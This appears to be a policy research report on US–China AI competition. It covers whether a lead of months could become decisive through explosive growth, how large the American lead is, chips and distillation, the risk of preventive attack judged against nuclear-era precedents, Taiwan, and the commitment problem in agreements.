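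A fixed lag therefore widens the ratio between leader and follower only if the growth rate rises. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, compares this to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch. The time between them stays the same, but the distance grows because both are moving faster. The table gives the leader's advantage at different growth rates, assuming each rate stays constant over the lag.

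| Time for output to double | Advantage with a four-month lead | Advantage with an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 1 year | 1.26 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 1 month | 16 | 256 |

Large economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. At that pace, an eight-month lead would hardly matter, but it would matter enormously if output doubled every month. The same arithmetic applies to the number of AI researchers a state can run, which could grow much faster than its number of factories.

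The result is very different if the other countries cannot follow. Suppose a state with 25 per cent of world output doubles its output every year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. Its share passes half after about 20 months and reaches about 71 per cent after three years and 90 per cent after five.

The leader's share of the world economy stops rising once other countries also start doubling their output every year. The leader would end up with about 56 per cent if they started two years after it, but only about 29 per cent if they started four months after it. Whether it ends up with 29 or 90 per cent therefore depends mostly on how long it can keep other countries from copying it.

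### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is a tentative essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It discusses whether a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule. It does not cover whether the state's rivals would use force to stop it.

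AGI might let an economy turn output directly into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, and this labour would then produce more output. Growth would get faster as the economy grew. In the essay's simplest model, output at time t is

Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Unlike in the four-month example, a larger economy now grows faster than a smaller one, even if neither leads in technology. Suppose one starts out twice as large as the other. Halfway to the date at which the formula makes its output infinite, it is three times as large, and nine tenths of the way there it is 11 times as large. Physical limits would stop growth before that date, but the gap could already be huge.

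Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a single economy. If the United States had 25 per cent of world output and the other countries traded among themselves, they would be the larger bloc and outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output at the start to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that point through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the essay estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. A 25 per cent share cannot itself rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73 per cent. Together with its allies, the United States already has more than half of world output.

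The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the first countries to industrialize pulled ahead of the rest. But Britain's rise took generations, and other countries eventually caught up.

No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, which makes essential machines. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of the total, and if its output then doubled every year, it would return to its earlier level in about 19 months. A government might accept that loss for permanent dominance, or threaten to end trade to get better terms.

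The objection Forethought finds hardest to answer is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had invented. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American AI might tell workers in German factories how to build better robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. A ban on such sales would cost the companies a great deal of revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

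The essay concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power at home might make that effort. Forethought thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their controls on chip exports to leave authoritarian countries behind. Allies would have some reason to hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology might be enough to reassure them.

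A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that spies and leakers work at an ordinary human pace, too slow to keep up with an intelligence explosion. On that view, even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. If a spy needs six months to steal a method and explain it at home, and the leader's AI doubles in capability every month, that AI will be 64 times as capable by then. If it doubles only once a year, it will be about 40 per cent more capable.

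Factories and machines will probably grow more slowly than software. Forethought estimates that after AGI, the world's stock of machines and buildings would take about a year to double, the pace assumed in the examples above. The essay also considers a single company that controls $1 trillion of this capital while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. The essay describes growth that fast as unlikely immediately after AGI, though its author later added that an explosion in AI software might make it more plausible.

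A leader might also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But a country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of those resources, unless the first to arrive could keep the others out.

### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many AI tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with an average gap of seven months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. In June David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*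 (2026).

Other measures suggest there is hardly any lead. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent on the LiveBench tests, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

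These findings conflict less than they seem to. Scores bunch together at the top of an easy test, so a small gap in points can hide a large gap in ability. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent on three mathematics competitions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI estimated that, overall, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

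The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. V4 matched American models that were about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's tests, which included private ones, it performed like a model eight months old. CAISI is part of the American government, which wants to be ahead, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. American developers may also overstate their models' performance. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a small research project, found that developers' own scores were about five percentage points too high on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. It also found that the gap varied from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent depending on the method.

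Estimates of the lead in months can depend on the tests used and the date of the comparison. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of tests to compare models from different years, because every test reflects the period in which it was designed. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months and eight index points behind the best closed ones. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would take nearly seven months to close. The four-month and seven-month figures can both be right if the frontier moves in jumps, but then the lead looks quite different just before and just after a big release.

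The open-weight lag is a useful guide to China's position, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. But it doesn't account for any closed models that Chinese companies have kept private, or for the lead American companies may have with models they haven't released. In June, for example, the Trump administration was still debating how to release two of Anthropic's models safely. A comparison of public models could therefore miss the systems that matter most to a government.

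An average can also hide a larger gap in abilities with military uses. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at least half a year behind the best closed models in cyber skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Given 41 software flaws to exploit, the best American models gained the most serious kind of control over the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models got through 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders, so the exercise shows little about what either country's AI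 could do to a protected military system.

By late November the gap may have widened. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a widely used index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Some of the difference is because the index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse. The article suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, but gives no calculation. Together, the estimates point to a lead of roughly six to nine months, plus an uncertain amount for unreleased models.

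### Chips and copying

The United States has a much larger lead in computing power. Segal reports that in May 2025 it had about 75 per cent of the total computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 per cent. These figures, now well over a year old, count chips by where they are, regardless of who uses them. Chinese companies have rented American-designed chips in other Asian countries, a practice that the new American controls of November target.

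China's own chips are weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's next AI chip will do about a twenty-fifth as many calculations a second as Nvidia's Rubin, at the low precision that companies use to run models. China could make up some of the difference by building more chips. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient ones. Qian argues that electricity cannot replace chips, and that industry uses almost two thirds of China's supply. She also doubts that China has an advantage in talent. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

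Chips matter even if China can copy American models. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, the United States would lose its lead in quality, but at the 2025 shares of computing power it could still run about five copies for every Chinese one. That advantage in numbers might be easier to accept than a lead of months in model quality.

Companies can also copy a better model without stealing it, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Many in the industry believe that Chinese laboratories have relied on this, though several of the laboratories deny it. Even an announcement can help competitors. Forethought notes that OpenAI made o1 much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computing. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think that espionage would make any American advantage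 short-lived.

Chinese companies are only six to nine months behind partly because American companies have worked so openly, and the gap could grow if American companies became more secretive. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly having more trouble copying other models' reasoning. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it cannot get enough chips.

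### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of this size into a decisive one. The evidence for one in 2026 is mixed. AI coding agents already do so much of the engineering that some acceleration would be unsurprising. But the best scores on Epoch AI's index have risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Progress clearly sped up once but has not visibly accelerated since.

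At 14 points a year, an eight-month lead amounts to about nine points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That advantage is useful, but it would hardly let a state dictate terms to a great power.

The straight line does not rule out an explosion, because ten points near the top of the index might represent a much larger gain in useful work than ten points lower down. AI could also be making researchers far more productive while the remaining problems get harder, and the two effects could roughly cancel out for a while.

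AI laboratories can look for signs that AI is speeding up their research by measuring how much of their code it writes or how much of their research it leads. Outsiders find these figures hard to check, and a company that sells AI has reason to prefer high ones. The figures also measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research goes. Suppose AI did a quarter of all research work instantly, and people did the rest at their old speed. Research would go only about a third faster. AI would have to do half of the work to double the speed, and nine tenths of it to make research ten times faster. Even then, researchers would need chips for their experiments, and automating the researchers would not increase the supply.

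In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Because this forecast is about what would happen after AI reached that milestone, it is not evidence that such an acceleration has begun.

Economists are mostly more cautious. A RAND model suggests that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to a country's yearly growth, though RAND does not present this scenario as a prediction. If the rest of the world grew at 3 per cent a year, a state with a quarter of world output would take about 30 years to reach half by growing 3.8 points faster, or 20 months by doubling its output every year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares forecasts that range from an economy barely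 different from today's to a completely transformed one. Given such wide disagreement, a government cannot rule out explosive growth, but it has little basis for assuming it.

### From better AI to weapons and factories

A state with better AI still has to turn it into something its armed forces or factories can use. Procurement and production take time, and Pimpale reports the worry that a new weapon might not work when first tried in real conditions.

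The time it takes to develop and build a weapon does not by itself remove a lead in AI. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead, and each side takes five years to design, test, buy and build a new weapon. The leader still has the weapon eight months earlier, but the rival has five years to respond. The rival can also overtake the leader by being slightly better at production, because shortening its own programme by only about 13 per cent is enough to draw level.

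If AI cut the whole process to one year, the rival would have to shorten its programme by two thirds to catch up. A lead in AI therefore matters most when it can be turned into military power quickly. Procurement delays would do little to protect the target of an attack that relied only on software.

Mitre's point that adoption matters more than invention may apply to economies as well as armed forces. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity shift power between states slowly, as many industries learn to use them. The states that train enough ordinary engineers to spread a technology widely gain the most. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in important areas of science, but the United States spread new manufacturing methods more effectively and became the leading industrial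 power. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in the best models will matter little.

That would not necessarily help China, which Ding thinks has been weaker at spreading technologies through its economy than at developing them. Slow diffusion can also leave followers further behind. In Coefficient Giving's model, firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person, and countries reach that point at different times. In the central scenario, late adoption of AI leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. Shortages of land, energy or materials could slow the leaders as well.

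Ding's examples come from technologies that people had to learn to use. A capable enough AI might do much of the work of adoption itself, by redesigning factories and training their staff. It would still have to wait for concrete to set and for power stations to connect to the grid, and it would need permission from managers, regulators and generals. Nobody knows how much of the usual delay in adoption comes from a shortage of skill, which AI could relieve, and how much comes from these other causes.

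### What would settle the question

The performance of Chinese models over the next year will be a fairly direct test of how much copying matters. If the new limits on chip rental and distillation widen their lag from seven or eight months to well over a year, a determined leader can probably lengthen its lead. If Chinese models keep pace on private tests, technology is spreading in ways that governments find hard to stop, and Forethought's main objection looks stronger.

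The best evidence of an intelligence explosion would be a laboratory that made faster progress with the same number of chips and people. If Epoch's trend rose from 14 points a year to 30 while spending on chips also soared, automated research might have had little to do with the increase. A laboratory's claims about automated research would be more credible if outside evaluators could check both its progress and its spending.

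Growth in factories would be easier to see. An economy whose stock of robots and power stations doubled every year would look nothing like a normal one, and even growth of 20 or 30 per cent a year across heavy industry would clearly stand out. If models kept improving quickly but output hardly changed, adoption would be the bottleneck, and the country with the best models could not easily use them to become more powerful than its rivals.

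Defence ministries could measure how long their armed forces take to field a weapon after engineers finish the design. If the United States cut that time to one year while China still took five, an eight-month lead in AI would become a lead of more than four and a half years in weapons.

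## Would governments see the shift coming and attack?

A lead in AI could become decisive without anyone going to war over it. For a preventive war to happen, leaders would have to notice the danger in time, believe that an attack would do lasting damage, and expect it to leave them better off than waiting. Patell and Guest say that estimates of how likely this is "vary dramatically", and they place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, at the high extreme.

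### RAND's estimate

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, is more reassuring. Burdette and Demelash suppose that AGI will transform the balance of power and consider what governments would do about it. After working through three scenarios, they judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

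The final report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both of the working paper's findings but compares preventive attacks instead of preventive wars. An attack can be much smaller than a war, so the new wording can more easily include sabotage that never escalates into one. For example, a cyberattack that ruined a training run might count as a preventive attack even if the victim never learned who did it.

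In *Import AI 430*, part of his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark quotes the four variables that RAND uses. A government deciding whether to attack considers what kind of shift in power to expect, how well an attack would work, and what the government would lose by attacking. It also considers whether conflict is inevitable because its rival will either attack or make excessive demands once it is stronger. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think change will be rapid and the first state to develop it will stay ahead.

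Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this puts people who advise governments in an awkward position. Convincing leaders that AGI will change everything may also make them more willing to attack, but saying little leaves them unprepared.

The worked example of preventive war suggests why a state might fight to keep a monopoly on AGI. Suppose the monopolist holds the whole prize, worth 10, and will drop to an even share of 5 if its rival catches up. A trailing state that still has an even share will drop from 5 to 0 if its rival gets a monopoly. Each has 5 to lose, but the monopolist is stronger. If its attack has an 80% chance of working, it should accept losses of up to 4 (ignoring any discount for time). If the trailing state's attack has only a 30% chance, it should accept losses of no more than 1.5.

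Fear of subjugation could reverse this. If the trailing state expected a further harm of 10 from living under its rival, it would accept losses of up to 4.5, slightly more than the monopolist would. RAND's second finding therefore seems most likely to hold if the trailing state expects defeat to be unpleasant but bearable.

### Decisions about nuclear programmes

Governments have faced this kind of choice repeatedly since 1945, when a rival was about to get nuclear weapons or build more of them.

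| Decision | Expected shift | Chance of success | Feared retaliation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States on the Soviet Union, 1945 to the early 1950s | End of the American monopoly, then a threat to American cities | Low, with too few bombs to force a surrender | Soviet conquest of Western Europe | No attack |
| United States on China, 1961–64 | A first Chinese bomb and more Chinese influence in Asia | Fair against known sites, but only for a delay | Chinese attacks on American allies, and a crisis with Moscow | No attack |
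| Soviet Union on China, 1969 | A Chinese arsenal able to reach Soviet cities | Good against known sites, poor against hidden weapons | A long land war, perhaps with a few nuclear strikes | Threats, then talks |
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | An Iraqi bomb | High, against a single reactor | Limited, since Iraq was already fighting Iran | Air strike |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | A Syrian bomb | High, against a single reactor | Missile attacks and perhaps a wider war | Air strike, kept secret |
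| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | An Iran able to build a bomb quickly | Uncertain, against deeply buried sites | Missiles fired at Israel and American bases | Air war |

The United States had the strongest position of any state on this list. Until 1949 it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it knew that its main rival was trying to build them. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, favored threatening the Soviet Union. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) simplifies his position a little when it says he proposed preventive nuclear strikes. He mostly wanted to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy, though he was prepared for the threat to fail.

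American planners doubted that an attack would work. In 1949 a military study assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or seriously slow its army's advance into Western Europe. NSC 68, a strategy review, rejected preventive war the following year for much the same reason, and added that many Americans would find it repugnant. The idea still took years to fade. In September 1953 Eisenhower, who later ruled out preventive war, wondered in a memo whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment.

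Kennedy worried greatly about a Chinese bomb. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear sites himself or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Meanwhile, a State Department study argued that a few Chinese bombs would hardly change the balance of power, that China would use them cautiously, and that a strike would only buy time. In September 1964, a month before China tested a bomb, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let the test happen than attack China without provocation.

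By 1969 China had nuclear weapons, but few that could reach the Soviet Union. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that March, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow meant it, but the threat helped persuade China to negotiate. The two prime ministers met at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began the next month. A state may therefore benefit from threatening a preventive attack even if it would never carry one out.

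Israel attacked reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. It bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before the Iraqis loaded the fuel, because hitting a working reactor could have spread radiation. In 2007 it first asked the United States to destroy the Syrian reactor, which North Korea had helped build. George W. Bush refused, partly because American intelligence agencies had low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. Israel then destroyed it and said nothing for more than ten years, which let Syria's president avoid retaliating. Both governments had seen much the same evidence, but Israel had far more to fear from a Syrian bomb.

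In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists, and the United States joined the attack with its heaviest bunker-busting bombs. Iran's allies in Lebanon and Syria had already suffered heavy defeats, which made retaliation less frightening. American officials' estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years. International inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

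The threat of retaliation seems to explain these choices better than the size of the expected shift in power. Washington and Moscow tolerated the most important shifts because the rival was a great power that could hit back. The attackers chose weaker countries without nuclear weapons. But the sample is tiny, and the strongest rivals also had the most dispersed programmes, so it is hard to separate fear of retaliation from doubts that an attack would succeed.

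A Ukrainian attack in June 2025 complicates this pattern slightly. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used smuggled drones to damage Russian bombers that can carry them, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. The two countries were already at war, but the attack shows that a state can destroy a nuclear power's valuable military assets without provoking nuclear retaliation.

The record gives some support to RAND's finding about monopolies. The United States and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons when they made these decisions, and most analysts believe that Israel did too, so all three were trying to preserve an advantage. The nearest example of an attack by a state without such an advantage is Iran's air raid on Osirak in September 1980, which did little damage. Iraq had invaded Iran days earlier, so the raid is weak evidence of whether a trailing state would start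 a war.

### How well governments saw it coming

Governments were often wrong about rivals' nuclear programmes. In July 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by the middle of 1953, but it tested its first one in August 1949. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack on the supposed source of plutonium might have left the real programme largely intact. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a bigger secret programme, and outsiders discovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

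They also made the opposite mistake. RAND recounts that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders promised to strike potential adversaries before they attacked. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, mainly on the grounds that Iraq was running banned weapons programmes. Inspectors later found that Iraq had abandoned them years before.

AI programmes will probably be harder to judge than nuclear ones. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium, and seismometers can detect a nuclear test. Rendall and colleagues describe AI as a technology that "escapes easy counting", and they consider current tests of it imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was winning. Hackers might also have been in one government's military networks for months without its knowledge, leaving it far weaker in a crisis than it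 thought.

Governments would not necessarily miss an intelligence explosion altogether. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible because companies have strong commercial reasons to publicise them. They also expect the leading states to reach each major milestone at nearly the same time. Even if one state did get ahead, they think uncertainty about the size and duration of its lead would discourage dramatic action. This is plausible while companies are selling their best models to the public, but would be much less so if they began to keep those models for themselves.

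### How far AI programmes differ

A government considering an attack on a nuclear programme usually has a recognisable deadline, such as the date when a reactor gets its fuel, but AI has no close equivalent. Delaney points out in a review for IAPS that the United States would not become supreme just by reaching superintelligence a week before China. Its advantage would depend on how far ahead it was, and China would probably remain a great power if its AI stayed nearly as good.

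Real governments often respond to doubt by waiting, whereas in the worked example doubt about the deadline gave a state a reason to attack early. In 1964, Johnson's advisers still had time to attack before China's nuclear test, but they chose to wait and see what China would do. Waiting was easier for them because a mistake would not have been fatal, since the United States could deter a China with ten bombs, or even a hundred.

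Superintelligence might not offer that second chance. If it gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival that waited too long would have no deterrent. No government in the table faced anything so bad, except perhaps Israel, whose leaders spoke of Iraqi and Iranian bombs as threats to the country's existence. Cold War restraint is therefore only limited evidence of what leaders would do if they were convinced that superintelligence would be decisive, though it is better evidence of what they would do if they had doubts.

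The targets also differ from Osirak, a single reactor that produced nothing Iraq's economy needed. A leading AI industry has data centres, power stations and chip suppliers spread across many sites, and ordinary businesses depend on them. Destroying it from the air would look like an attack on the whole country. An attacker could instead steal model weights, corrupt training data or threaten researchers, all of which would be cheaper and easier to deny than an air raid. AI rivalry between great powers could therefore combine the stakes of the early Cold War with the methods of a covert campaign like Israel's against Iran, which went on for years before the bombing started.

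### Why beliefs matter more than capability

In his chapter in the same collection, Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for peace than how soon it arrives or what it can do. He says two things have to happen for AI to cause a war. First, it must give leaders a motive to use force, such as insecurity, overconfidence or confusion. Second, deterrence must fail, meaning that leaders decide an attack is a good idea despite the risks. Writers on AI tend to discuss only the motive, but Mueller thinks history is full of hostile governments that had motives and were still deterred.

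On this view, a correct argument that no AI could disarm a nuclear power would not prevent a war if a frightened government didn't believe it. A false belief could also keep the peace, because a government that wrongly dismissed superintelligence as hype would do nothing while its rival built it.

Mueller expects war between great powers to remain the easiest kind to prevent, because the damage it would do is so obvious. He also thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, which would make Brundage's "flash war" unlikely. He worries more about small or secret attacks, because leaders may think these are safe and a small conflict can grow into a big one. He says major wars usually happen because clever leaders with fairly good information make poor decisions.

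His chapter describes three ways to avert an attack on a country's AI.

A government can practise denial by hiding its data centres, strengthening them or building spare ones. It has to pay for these measures in advance, and an enemy can look for whatever it left unprotected. Mueller adds in a footnote that denial works only if attacking brings heavy losses. In the worked example, an attack with a 5 per cent chance of saving an even share is still worth losses of up to 0.25. A missile strike on a great power would bring far greater losses than that, but an attack by a team of hackers might not. Denial can also lead to aggression if a government decides that the best protection is to destroy its rival's weapons first.

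A threat to retaliate in kind is a weak deterrent, because a state that is losing the race would give up its own data centres to destroy better ones. The victim would have to threaten something the attacker values more, but the attacker may doubt that the victim would go that far over the loss of some servers. The victim also has to know whom to punish, so threats do little to deter a government that expects to stay hidden. In four runs of a RAND exercise, described by Predd and colleagues, players acting as senior American officials responded to a cyberattack differently depending on who they believed was behind it.

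Reassurance means making peace look better than war. In 1941 Japan attacked a much stronger United States because its leaders thought the alternative was steady decline, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders reasoning similarly if they were about to lose the race to AGI. Patell and Guest propose that the United States demonstrate "restraint", meaning a decision not to threaten its adversaries' existence even if it gains AI that would let it overwhelm them. They do not claim that this is necessarily the best option. But it would not have to convince Beijing completely, since a modest increase in confidence in American restraint might be enough to keep China from attacking.

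Mueller thinks it is hard for the United States and China to reassure each other at present. A country's reputation changes slowly, and when its words and actions conflict, foreigners believe the actions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that a government could leave its AI exposed to attack to prove its good intentions. Washington would find this hard even if it wanted to, because the American AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and is mostly privately owned.

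Mueller's simplest advice to the United States for lowering the risk of a preventive attack is to avoid exaggerating how much AGI could increase its owner's military power. He admits that the government has little control over this. AI companies have a strong incentive to tell investors that AGI will change everything, and Chinese officials can hear them too.

### What Washington and Beijing appear to believe

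American leaders say that AI will decide who leads the world. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump has insisted that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". A government this confident has little reason to start a war to avoid falling behind. The export controls on chips are preventive, meant to hold China back before it catches up, but they rely on economic pressure. They suggest that Washington thinks the stakes are high enough to accept some economic losses, but accepting a war would be a much bigger step.

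RAND's finding about monopolies suggests that the harder test would come later, if the United States gained sole possession of AGI and China was about to match it. Officials who had promised permanent leadership would then have to decide how to respond. In talking about winning the race, they have not said what they would do.

Chinese statements put more weight on using AI throughout the economy and the armed forces. The government's 2017 development plan called AI a new focus of international competition and set a goal of world leadership by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about using AI in industry, science and public services. China's 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Chinese military writers have since discussed it at length. They mostly mean faster command decisions, drone swarms and better use of data, and they rarely suggest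 that one breakthrough could settle the contest between great powers.

China's public policy looks more like the "fast follower" strategy that Mueller describes than a race to superintelligence. Under that strategy, China would let the Americans do the expensive early research, copy the results, and count on being better at using them. A preventive attack would then be self-defeating, because it would destroy the research that China hoped to copy. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that the US government could control an AGI owned by a private company.

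Public statements are an imperfect guide, because Chinese leaders who feared an American superintelligence would have good reason not to say so. But a government that expected to be at its rival's mercy within a few years would probably act. It might start an emergency programme of its own, put its nuclear forces on higher alert, or make open threats, as the Soviet Union did in 1969. The fast-follower strategy also works only if China can stay close behind, so Chinese leaders would lose their best reason for patience if the new American limits on chips and copying opened a much wider gap.

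Beliefs can also change quickly. The first Soviet nuclear test surprised American leaders, and about five months later Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. He responded by racing, which fits the general pattern in the table.

Simulated crises offer some evidence about what might change leaders' minds. In early 2023, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington ran a series of games for *Algorithmic Stability* with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The researchers randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its national security system. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies.

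This result can be reconciled with the RAND exercises of Predd and colleagues, in which players who expected a lasting first-mover advantage were more aggressive. Experienced officials may not care much if a rival has somewhat better software, but care a great deal if they think it is about to win for good. The CSIS games had the stronger design, because what each player knew about the rival was assigned at random. In the RAND exercises, players who were already inclined to be aggressive may also have been more likely to believe in a lasting advantage. But the CSIS games took place before most officials had thought seriously about superintelligence.

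### Taiwan

The United States and China could also end up fighting over AI without either deciding to attack the other's AI industry. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including most of Nvidia's AI chips. China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force, and the United States might fight to defend it.

A Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI might prefer a blockade of Taiwan to an attack on data centres in Texas. A blockade would not require striking American territory, and Beijing could present it as an internal matter. But it would work slowly, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running. By Segal's figures, the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China in May 2025. If the American total stopped growing while China's doubled every year, China would need about two years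 and four months to catch up. The American total would still grow somewhat, since TSMC and others also make advanced chips outside Taiwan. A war would probably also hurt China's own chip supply.

A blockade of Taiwan would be almost useless as a last-minute response to an intelligence explosion. China would have to start it years earlier, while it was still unsure whether superintelligence was coming or would matter. A war over Taiwan's chips therefore fits poorly with the theory that danger peaks just before superintelligence.

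While Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips freely, a war that wrecked its factories would have hurt both China and the United States. The more American export controls cut China off from those chips, the less China has to lose if production stops. But AI has also made Taiwan more valuable to the United States, which may make an American promise to defend it more believable. If chip factories in the United States could replace most of Taiwan's output, American leaders would have less reason to fight, and Chinese leaders might find that promise less believable.

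AI could also affect the outcome of an invasion. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that if both sides can break into each other's military networks, neither will be confident that a complicated operation will work. A commander whose systems failed could not tell whether the enemy or his own engineers were responsible. An invasion across the Taiwan Strait would be extremely complicated, so Fearon thinks this doubt might mildly favour peace. If only one side could break in, or could find and remove every intruder from its own systems, that side might become much bolder, at least for a while. He recommends that the United States protect its missiles in the region with the methods used for nuclear forces, such as moving them around and putting them on submarines.

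The war could also begin for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, such as a declaration of independence or a collision at sea. Mueller notes that once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces, or to force concessions. Neither government would need strong views about superintelligence beforehand. But if war began when one of them was close to building it, the other would already be suffering many of the harms that had kept it from attacking data centres in peacetime.

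## Would agreements survive the shift, and could AI enforce them?

The commitment problem is the main obstacle to every form of power sharing, whether a moratorium, a joint project or a promise to leave weaker states alone. The agreement has to hold even after one side becomes strong enough to ignore it. Some researchers want to ensure that a side would lose a great deal by breaking its promise. Others hope that AI could check that promises are kept, or enforce them.

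### Why promises weaken as power grows

As the United States grew stronger, it would be more tempted to break a promise not to threaten China's survival, and the losses that usually deter states from breaking treaties would matter less to it, as Delaney noted. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

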